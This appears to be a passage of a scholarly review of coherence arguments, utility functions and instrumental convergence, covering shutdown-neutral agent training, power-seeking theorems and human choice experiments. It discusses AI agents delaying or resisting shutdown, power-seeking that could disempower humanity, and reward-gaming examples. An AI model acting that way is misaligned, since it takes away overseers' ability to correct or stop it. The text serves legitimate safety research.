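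Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity plausibly outweigh the advantages, and he rejects premise 2 as it stands. He accepts a weaker version, in which development pushes AI towards approximate consistency, especially in situations that are common for a system and carry a serious risk of exploitation. An AI might then behave much like a utility maximiser when it bargains with people and much less like one elsewhere. He doesn't quantify the advantages or disadvantages, and he leaves open whether AI systems would exploit each other in ways that people do not.

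### Inconsistency as a source of pressure

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments can affect AI systems indirectly, through the incentives that inconsistency creates. A system or its makers may have reason to make its preferences more consistent, and consistent systems may outcompete inconsistent ones.

She imagines a program called Assistant-Bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. The bot upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership whose extra classes its owner can't attend. An observer could invent a preference that explains all three choices, such as a liking for agreeing to things. But if the bot really wants its owner to have a better membership and more money, and weighs these aims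 differently at each step, it is wasting money that it values and so has a reason to change.

This reason depends on what happens inside the system, even if its behaviour looks consistent from outside. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying each other's company, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple have a conflict, and once they resolve it they will probably drive off.

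Grace also thinks that resolving such conflicts usually makes a system more goal-directed. Suppose a system values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, depending on how someone presents the trade. If it gives fifteen blue balls for a red one and later trades it back for ten, it loses five blue balls. A reform would probably settle on a single value, such as twelve, and would be unlikely to add an unrelated desire. The reformed system would want nearly the same things as before and waste less in getting them. Grace presents this as a plausible guess about many kinds of reform. It is most convincing for systems that already care about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, and she expects most AI systems with preferences to be like this.

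Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistent preferences is, but her argument implies that it would be stronger when inconsistency causes large and frequent losses. The system or its makers must also be able to notice the inconsistency, care about it, and correct it with reasonable effort. If a system has nothing like preferences and only tends to behave in certain ways, the argument may not apply to it directly, although its makers could still want it to behave differently.

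Humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, which is evidence that the pressure towards consistency can be weak. Grace doesn't think this settles the matter for AI, because computers have quickly done things that took humans a very long time, and because other pressures may have kept people inconsistent. For example, hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal.

Some of the pressure comes from a system's owner, and would remain even if the system were perfectly consistent. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI's preferences don't contradict each other, but the AI and its owner could have done better together, so the owner has a reason to change the AI. This commercial pressure pushes a system towards its owner's preferences, so it would make the system more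 consistent only to the extent that the owner's preferences are consistent.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers could also reward consistency directly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a way to do this for large language models. Andrews, an economist at MIT, offers three measures of inconsistency and proves two mathematical results about them, but he has not trained a model with his method. For each measure, a developer writes a set of questions, puts them to the model, and calculates how far its answers are from the nearest consistent set of beliefs or preferences. The developer can use this distance as a test score or as a penalty in training, and doesn't need to know the right answers to the questions.

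One penalty for probabilities is the profit that a bookmaker could guarantee, divided by the total face value of the tickets he sells. If a model, like the man in the earlier example, gives a 60 per cent chance both to rain and to no rain, the bookmaker makes 20p on two £1 tickets, so the penalty is 0.1. If the model lowers its chance of no rain to 50 per cent, the penalty falls to 0.05, and at 40 per cent it disappears. The penalty shrinks steadily as the answers improve, which makes it useful as a training signal.

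Another applies to shopping choices. Suppose a model has £10 to spend on fruit. When apples cost £2 and bananas £1, it buys four apples and two bananas. When the prices are swapped, it buys two apples and four bananas. Each time, the basket it rejected would have cost only £8, so its choices seem to show that it prefers each basket to the other. To remove the contradiction, an observer would have to pretend the model had only 80 per cent of its budget, so the penalty is the remaining 20 per cent, or 0.2.

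The third penalty combines beliefs and preferences. The model divides money among investments that pay out in different circumstances, and the developer checks whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function could explain all its decisions. Andrews proves that this penalty is zero exactly when such an explanation exists, provided that the utility function gives each extra pound no more value than the one before. He also shows that the shopping penalty reliably detects any inconsistency in the choices if the developer draws the prices at random. The penalty can miss some contradictions when two baskets cost exactly the same, but with random prices such ties have a probability of zero.

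Andrews relies on other researchers for evidence that training can make models more consistent. In one experiment he cites, Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast events, and its forecasts contradicted each other less afterwards, even though the researchers had not trained it for consistency. This is an example of the pressure that Bales and Grace describe, but it concerns beliefs, and a model with consistent beliefs can still have inconsistent preferences. Developers can also reduce consistency without meaning to. Wen found that telling models to act as specialists, such as biotechnology experts or economists, made their shopping choices much less consistent.

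Even a penalty of zero would not determine the model's objective. For example, a model that spent its whole budget on bananas at any price would pass the shopping test. Andrews emphasises that a perfectly consistent model's beliefs and utility function "could be terrible", so he recommends using the penalties only alongside other kinds of training and testing.

Developers would also have to decide which kind of consistency to enforce. The strictest kind would penalise a model for preferring bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. Andrews thinks some people might want a system facing real uncertainty to have this preference, and he suggests weaker conditions that would permit it.

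The shopping penalty would also discourage preferential gaps. The earlier agent with gaps in its preferences between baskets of apples and bananas could easily make both purchases above, because it can't rank these two baskets. It would not have contradicted itself, but it would still receive a penalty of 0.2, and training would push it to complete its preferences.

### Building systems with gaps in their preferences

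Some researchers want to preserve such gaps. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate medical care, should not rank all outcomes in a single order. His reason is that moral judgements which most people find compelling can contradict each other. He takes an example from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which involves four conditions for comparing populations:

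- Some population of equally and very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Making everyone in a population happier, while adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make it worse.
- If enough badly off people join a happy group, it would be at least as good for everyone to share one level of welfare, even a level only slightly above that of the worst off.
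- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally happy and happier than anyone in the second, the first is better.

Suppose a very happy life is rated 100 and a life barely worth living is rated 1. If we take the happy population from the first condition, make its members slightly happier, and add a vast number of people at 1, the result is no worse by the second condition. Moving everyone to 2 is at least as good by the third condition, and then raising everyone to 3 is better by the fourth. The final population must be better than the original. But lives at 3 are still barely worth living, so by the first condition the original population is at least as good as the final one. No single ranking can therefore satisfy all four conditions.

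Eckersley would let the AI leave some of these comparisons undecided. It has to leave at least two of the four undecided, because if only one were, the other three would settle it by transitivity. Alternatively, the AI could assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. In a cycle of *n* + 1 comparisons, at least one must be 1/(*n* + 1) or more.

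An undecided system might ask a person, choose at random, look for a better option or do nothing, and Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Developers could still build a system that violates one of the conditions in his theorems, but he thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which condition to give up.

He also conjectures that powerful systems with fixed, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while systems with uncertain objectives won't unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. The exception could be important because people who can switch an AI off may threaten almost every objective it might have.

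Thornley wants AI agents to have gaps in their preferences about when they are shut down. According to several theorems, AI agents will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, but these theorems all assume complete preferences, meaning preferences without gaps. If an agent were indifferent between an early and a late shutdown, a slight improvement to either would make the agent prefer it, but a slight improvement would not close a gap. Thornley therefore proposes that developers train agents to have preferences only between possible futures in which they run for the same length of time. For example, a trading agent might prefer earning £200 to earning £100 before a shutdown on Friday, but have no preference between earning £100 before a shutdown on Friday and earning £1 million before a shutdown on Sunday. He argues that, under some further conditions, such an agent would never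 give up anything to change when it is shut down.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, but treats shutdown as part of a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences. Thornley's proposal has the advantage that researchers have tested it on trained systems.

In the first test, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid. The agents could press a button to delay their shutdown. An agent counts as having no preference between a short and a long run if it chooses between them at random, so the training has to reward random choice. The agent plays many rounds on the same grid, and for collecting a coin it receives

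λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, *i* is the number of the round, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run in both of its first two rounds. If it collects all it can in the third, it will receive 0.9 for another long run but about 1.11 for a short one. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and to collect as much as possible in either case.

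Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used two algorithms to train more advanced agents on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 unseen grids. They measured neutrality, which is highest when an agent chooses each length equally often, and usefulness, which is the share of the available coins that an agent collects given the length it has chosen. The agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 on both measures and were 11 or 18 per cent more useful than conventionally trained agents, depending on the algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept the agents from learning the training grids too closely.

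A later version of the work, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written multiple-choice problems. Before training, Qwen gave the longer run an average probability of more than 99 per cent. Afterwards, both models divided their choices almost evenly between the best short run and the best long run. The study then offered them an option they had not met in training, which made a later shutdown more likely but lowered the score for a run of any given length. Taking the option raised the expected score overall, so a model that maximised its expected score would take it and a neutral one would not. Training reduced the average probability of taking it from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama.

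These are large reductions, but a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when delaying it would have improved its score for every length of run, which suggests that it had partly learned a cruder rule against influencing shutdown. Both models only chose among written options, and the tests don't show whether the gaps in their preferences would survive later training for performance.

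One reply in the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that gaps of this kind would not by themselves stop an agent from creating other agents. It adds that exact copies would share the original's neutrality, and that an agent that wanted successors with different preferences would probably have to train them, with no guarantee of success.

Thorstad (2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*) objects that neutral agents perform badly whenever they could achieve more by running for longer. Suppose a short run yields a coin worth 2 and a long run yields a coin worth 4. A neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. The neutral agent would still get the maximum usefulness score in both cases, because the score compares each run only with the best run of the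 same length. The higher usefulness scores of Cullen and colleagues' agents therefore don't refute the objection. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

Thorstad thinks researchers need better evidence of how readily AI would resist shutdown before they can judge whether this loss is worth accepting. Developers who select systems by results may not wait for that evidence. They would tend to favour agents that prefer to keep running when doing so helps the agents achieve more. This selection could remove the gaps in preferences that Thornley wants, even if nobody ever tried to exploit those gaps.

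## What a utility function would tell us about behaviour

If an AI became fully consistent, so that some utility function fitted every choice it made, an observer who knew only this couldn't predict anything the AI would do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued this in 2018 by giving a method for constructing a utility function to fit any given behaviour.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

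Call everything that has happened to a system so far its history. For each history *h* and each action *a* open to the system, set

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 if it would not.

The system then earns a point at every step, and a system that behaved differently would earn fewer. Whatever it does is optimal.

Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. Suppose a fixed, meaningless pattern drives its motors, so that over three seconds it twitches, lies still and twitches again. If a utility function gives one point for each second in which the robot follows this pattern, its behaviour scores 3, and the seven other possible sequences score at most 2. So the robot maximises expected utility perfectly, although it isn't trying to achieve anything.

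The recipe fails if the robot could earn more points by departing from its actual behaviour. Suppose that twitching at the start burns out the motor after three seconds, while lying still at the start would let the robot run for ten. The robot could give up the first point and collect nine later, so its actual behaviour would not be optimal. Giving no points for anything after the first departure from the pattern fixes this. Unlike a machine that wanted to twitch as much as possible, the robot has no reason to protect its motor, and if it breaks, its utility function ranks breaking at that moment above everything else.

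Bales shows that the same trick can explain circular trades that seem to violate transitivity. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, which is consistent with transitive preferences. Such explanations are sometimes correct. For example, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is not being money-pumped, because they wanted to be in each place at a different time.

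The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is still useful for compressing information. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, but if an agent's preferences are transitive, one ranking settles them all. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, yet ten utilities are enough to settle every choice between them. But the theorem allows those utilities to be any numbers. An AI that could foresee every consequence of its actions with certainty would never face a lottery, so the theorem would require little more of it than a transitive ranking of outcomes. If we would still fear such an AI, it must be because of what it ranks highest.

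### Restricting the utility function

One could object that Shah's recipe shouldn't be allowed to award points for actions. If utility can depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, and not on how that state came about, then no utility function that values money can explain the trader's choices, because the trader ends up with the apple it started with and threepence less.

This restriction gives the theory some content, but no theorem requires an AI's preferences to take this form. The restriction would also exclude many ordinary human concerns. For example, a voter may care whether the new president won the vote or forged the count, even if the president would govern the same way in either case.

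One defender of the original argument has replied that training would rule out systems that go round in circles, although the theorem does not. Developers grade systems on results, so such a system would score badly, and training would remove whatever made it behave that way. This argument is reasonable, and it is stronger where developers reward systems for completing tasks with checkable results. But it depends entirely on a claim about training that could be true of some systems and not others.

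Another approach is to assume that the system has a use for resources. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe and tries to maximise total utility. The agent is willing to drain any region it doesn't care about, and prefers to do so if the resources would produce more utility elsewhere. That would be bad for people living in such a region. The twitching robot is harmless because extra resources would not raise its score. The model therefore supports a worrying conclusion only for agents that can always use more resources and don't care what happens to the people they take them from.

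Simplicity is a more promising restriction, but a goal's scope matters more. A capable system can't work from a table listing the right action for every possible history, because no computer could store one. Bales adds that simple utility functions are easier to compute with and that successful agents may tend to have them. However, simplicity doesn't rule out "always twitch", and equally simple goals can differ in scope. Bales gives the example of a utility function that awards one point for every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. An AI with this function would have reason to survive and acquire resources. It would have much less reason to do either if its goal were "win this game by noon", which is just as simple.

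Even if an observer knew what the system would do in every possible situation, some utility function would fit all of that behaviour, because Shah's recipe already covers histories that never occur. But varying the circumstances does help to distinguish between goals. If someone pins down the robot's arm, the robot that merely twitches will send the same signals to its motor as before, while a robot that wanted to twitch would try to get free.

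### Goals as the best way to predict a system

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts that every system maximises some utility function, but counts a system as goal-directed if treating it as a utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it.

Efficiency could mean saving time. Someone playing against a chess program could predict its next move by working through its code by hand, but it would be faster to ask which move would help it win. Efficiency could also mean a shorter description. To predict the twitching robot, one could write a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly, or one that models the whole world and searches for the action with the highest utility. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate. Saying that the robot maximises a utility function that rewards whatever it does therefore doesn't explain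 its behaviour.

Shah replied that many people can best predict a laptop by treating it as wanting things, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This objection works against a definition based on what is convenient for a particular person, but it is weaker against the one based on the shortest program, which doesn't depend on how much the owner knows about laptops. An animal such as a mouse would probably count as goal-directed under either definition, so whether a system is dangerous must also depend on something else, such as how capable it is.

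Researchers can't tell whether the utility model predicts a system best until they know how the system behaves. For an AI that nobody has built, they would have to work out its behaviour first, and they could then check directly whether it would deceive or harm anyone.

Grace's argument that inconsistency creates pressure to change avoids some of this because it concerns the preferences inside a system. One critic answered that nobody can yet say what counts as a preference inside a real machine. If a preference is whatever tends to favour certain outcomes across circumstances, it is again defined by behaviour. The critic thought that better arguments for consistency would not help much, because we lack an account of what it means for a real system to have goals.

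The critic compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points run out. Mathematicians could prove theorems about health points, but a surgeon who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work. A defender responded that a proof that doctors should treat casualties as if they had health points would be a real advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". The critic agreed that such a system might help doctors set priorities, but he objected to using it to design organs, and likewise to using utility functions to reason about how an AI's mind will work.

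Bales also concludes that the expected utility model becomes informative only if researchers can narrow down which utility functions an AI might have and what probabilities it assigns. They might do this by studying today's training methods, if future systems descend from them, or through general considerations such as simplicity. Needing this information removes much of the argument's appeal, which was that it seemed to require almost no knowledge of the system. Knowing an AI's likely goals may also be more useful than the mathematics. Bales would still keep expected utility as a model, alongside game theory and looser ideas about goals.

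### Preferences about outcomes and preferences about conduct

A utility function can represent an agent that cares about how it acts, as well as one that cares only about how things turn out. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

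That refusal could come from either kind of preference. To tell which, suppose he could stop a gang from robbing two banks tomorrow by robbing one tonight. He would rob the bank if he wanted as few robberies as possible, but he would refuse if he objected to committing robbery himself, even though refusing would result in one more robbery.

Both attitudes can be consistent. The utility function for the second gives a very low value to any history in which he robs a bank. An observer who assumed that all utility functions rank only final results would predict his behaviour wrongly, and the error would matter most when breaking a rule was the most effective way to achieve a goal.

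### From having goals to seeking power

The usual argument that an AI with a utility function would be dangerous is that it would pursue things useful for many different goals, such as the survival and resources that Omohundro's chess robot would seek. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents would pursue such things whatever their ultimate goals were.

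Thorstad divides the thesis into three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

He thinks writers often argue for Goal Realization and then rely on one of the stronger claims. The bank example shows why Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization. Money is useful to most people, but their other values limit what they will do to get it. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim still, since most people work for a salary and very few try to rule the world.

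One defence of the strongest claim is that developers will build AI systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that small errors would not be enough. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would have a flawed goal, but an AI would threaten humanity only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or valued something else so highly that it would accept disempowerment to get it.

Training does produce errors. One agent was rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, later collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems and language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused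 and gave moral reasons.

The refusal is evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real tools and a score to raise, because a system can understand a moral reason without acting on it. Thorstad recognises this distinction in his 2024 paper, where he says that anyone who expects superintelligent agents to lack moral motivation must argue for it instead of assuming it. Anyone who expects errors in training to cause catastrophe must also show that the errors will grow large enough, and the tomato and key examples don't show that.

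### What the mathematics shows about power

Other researchers have tried to prove that AI agents will seek power. The best-known theorems come from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 compared the positions an agent can reach by counting ways of rearranging its rewards. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room, where it can choose between two other final states. Assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states in every possible order. In four of the six orders, the best state is in the room, so the agent does better by staying on in most arrangements. More generally, agents tend to do better by keeping their options open.

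Thorstad first objects that keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their results extend to taking resources from others. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options, because it would leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a place called Dreamland, where the agent can move freely between many harmless states, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland has four final states and the room still has two, the best state is in Dreamland in two thirds of all arrangements. If the counting argument is sound, engineers could make AI safe by adding enough harmless states to Dreamland. But counting states is a poor guide to what a clever agent will do if it would see that these states are all much the same,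 and the original argument about shutdown is then doubtful too.

Thorstad's deepest objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its rewards. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at minus 100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would greatly increase the number of arrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. An AI's goals likewise come from a particular course of training rather than a random draw.

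The best reply to Thorstad's 2024 paper is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney gives a more general proof that power is useful, and he is careful about how much it predicts. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, although he doubts that money-pump arguments justify this assumption. The agent's utility function is random in a way that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no utility function, and makes the agent almost certain to care about something.

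For Tarsney, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first, since it gives up nothing and may gain something. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to do so.

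Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had shut down. This argument doesn't rely on counting states, so Dreamland does not refute it. But it relies on the idealisation that the two outcomes are the same. They differ for an agent that cares about whether it obeyed an order to shut down, since staying on would mean ignoring the order.

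Most real choices give an agent some options and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can predict a random agent's choice in all such cases. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent veto an outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it boost one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The expected utilities depend on what the agent is like:

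| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Finds three outcomes good (1) and one bad (0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Finds one outcome good (1) and three bad (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the veto, while one that is hard to please wants the boost, so we can't say which position an agent would treat as more powerful unless we know which sort it is.

The problem largely disappears when an agent can gain absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, including its favourite, so no position could be better for it. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power. If AI systems had to live among many rivals, and seeking power was risky and required sacrifices, the thesis might be of little help in predicting what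 they would do.

An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them proposed. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, which is the case that worries people about AI.

Tarsney's proof strengthens Goal Realization and gives a limited form of Goal Pursuit, but it doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It also doesn't answer Thorstad's deepest objection, because Tarsney does not claim that developers will produce AI systems with random goals. He rightly argues that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be alarming, but his theorem can't establish that probability.

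Preferences about conduct make the theorem even less applicable to real systems. Tarsney accepts that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse it even when it would be useful. But he argues that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so on balance agents might still lean towards it. Developers do know something about their agents, because they can try to train in an aversion. Theorems about utility functions cannot show whether that aversion would hold when power was the quickest way to finish a task, because that depends on the training.

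## What studies of human choice show about utility functions

People are intelligent agents, so their choices can test the idea that an intelligent agent must have a utility function. Since the early 1950s, economists and psychologists have checked human choices against the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, mostly by asking volunteers to choose between gambles. They have good evidence that people violate independence, at least in some settings. They still disagree about how often people violate transitivity, the condition an agent must violate to be exploited by the simplest money pump.

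### Allais's two questions

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of questions that became the standard test of independence. Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) invites readers to answer them before reading on. With dollars in place of Allais's francs, they are:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First question | $1 million for certain | 10 per cent chance of $5 million, 89 per cent chance of $1 million, 1 per cent chance of nothing |
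| Second question | 11 per cent chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10 per cent chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the sure million in the first question and the chance of $5 million in the second. Suppose some utility function explained both choices. Give winning nothing a utility of 0, and write *m* for the utility of $1 million and *h* for the utility of $5 million. The first choice requires

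*m* > 0.10*h* + 0.89*m*, and therefore 0.11*m* > 0.10*h*

while the second requires

0.10*h* > 0.11*m*

Both can't be true. The values of *m* and *h* could be anything, so a strong dislike of risk doesn't remove the contradiction.

Both questions can be described as drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. Eleven of the tickets offer the same choice both times: $1 million on all of them, or $5 million on ten and nothing on one. The other 89 pay $1 million in the first question and nothing in the second, whichever option you pick. The pattern violates independence because the questions differ only in those 89 tickets, which your choice doesn't affect.

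Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern well either. The two options differ in expected utility by the same amount in both questions, 0.11*m* − 0.10*h*, so random slips should produce the opposite combination of answers about as often. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller, imaginary sums. In the first question 82 per cent took the sure payment, and in the second 83 per cent took the riskier option.

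Whether the Allais paradox appears depends heavily on how experimenters ask the questions. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, the middle prize is close to the top one, and the experimenter lists the probability of each prize instead of describing a gamble in stages. In some designs it tends to reverse, with people gambling in the first question and playing safe in the second. This reversed pattern contradicts expected utility just as much, since it only swaps the two inequalities. The review weakens the claim that people have a fixed taste for certainty, but it doesn't show that they maximise expected utility.

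Kahneman and Tversky also found the common-ratio effect. When people were offered either 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, 80 per cent of them took the sure sum. When both chances were a quarter as large (25 per cent and 20 per cent), 65 per cent preferred the chance of 4,000. Dividing both expected utilities by four can't change which is larger. But it brings them closer together, which makes mistakes easier, so this test is less clean than Allais's. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reviewed 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that this effect, too, varies systematically with the design of the experiment.

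### Choices that go round in a circle

A person can violate independence and still rank all her options in order. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for people who could not, using five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
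| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed volunteers gambles in which the prize was written as a number but the chance of winning appeared only as the black part of a disc, so similar chances looked much alike. He expected some people to ignore small differences in the chances and take the bigger prize, but to take the better chance when the difference was large. They would choose gamble a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

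Tversky gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary test and invited back the eight whose answers leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student picked a over b in 75 per cent of trials, b over c in 85, c over d in 80 and d over e in 85, yet picked e over a in 85 per cent. If we count a gamble as preferred when a student chose it more than half the time, six of the eight had circular preferences. Another student described his method almost as Tversky had predicted. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the student said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

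Tversky wanted to know whether anyone's choices would reliably form a cycle, and did not try to estimate how common this is. The cycles also depended on how far apart the gambles' chances of winning were. Of 36 other students he tested, 13 showed the pattern on the original set, but only six did when he doubled those gaps.

In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that such data need not come from circular preferences at all. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and lets him propose two places, from which she picks the nearer. She teaches in a different building each day:

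| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over many weeks, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her overall choices form a cycle even though she ranks the three places consistently on any given day. The arithmetic is the same as for the company board whose majority votes form a cycle, with each day's ranking in place of a director's.

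A random utility model, in which choices come from one fixed ranking with random noise added, can't describe this professor, because the noise would have to outweigh the ranking in at least one pair. Regenwetter and colleagues instead assume that a person has some transitive ranking at every moment, but that the ranking may change between moments. This assumption is testable. Whenever someone ranks x above y and y above z, she must also rank x above z, so for any three options the chances of choosing each over another must satisfy

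P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The professor's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Suppose a colleague chose the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. No sequence of changing rankings could produce these percentages, even though they look more orderly than the professor's, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1.

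Tversky's first student exceeds the limit too. He chose a over d in 45 per cent of trials, d over e in 85 per cent and a over e in 15 per cent, which gives 1.15. With only 20 choices per pair, though, chance could easily account for the excess. Regenwetter and colleagues tested for this and found that only one of the eight students violated the limits by significantly more than chance would explain. They then ran a new experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 unscreened volunteers, who each made 818 choices. Only one volunteer violated the limits significantly. So did 4 of 107 data sets from earlier research, about as many as chance alone would produce.

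Even if they are right, these people don't have a utility function in the sense that matters for predicting AI. The professor has good reason to want different places on different days, but a gambler whose ranking of gambles changes for no reason is in a weaker position. A vendor could charge her for a swap each time her ranking changed and eventually return her to the gamble she started with.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, re-examined the question with data on 116 people from Tversky's study and four replications. They tested models in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances. For example, a person might count two points for each step in the prize, but 1, 4, 9 and 16 points for one, two, three and four steps in the chance, because small differences in chance barely register. Between a and b, which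 are one step apart, the prize outweighs the chance by 2 points to 1. The same is true of every neighbouring pair. Between a and e, which are four steps apart, the chance outweighs the prize by 16 to 8. The person's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though they consider all the information in every choice.

Ranyard and colleagues found strong evidence for a circular model over every transitive one, including the model with changing rankings, for three of Tversky's eight students. The choices of three more fitted a model whose majority choices form a cycle, but changing rankings could also have produced them. The other two were consistent. Ranyard and colleagues also summarise earlier analyses of the replications, which found strong evidence against changing rankings for about a quarter of the participants. So some people probably have circular preferences, at least over gambles that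 researchers designed to produce them.

Other gambles may produce cycles more readily. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based theirs on a mathematical paradox. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes in pounds:

- X pays 2, 4 or 9.
- Y pays 1, 6 or 8.
- Z pays 3, 5 or 7.

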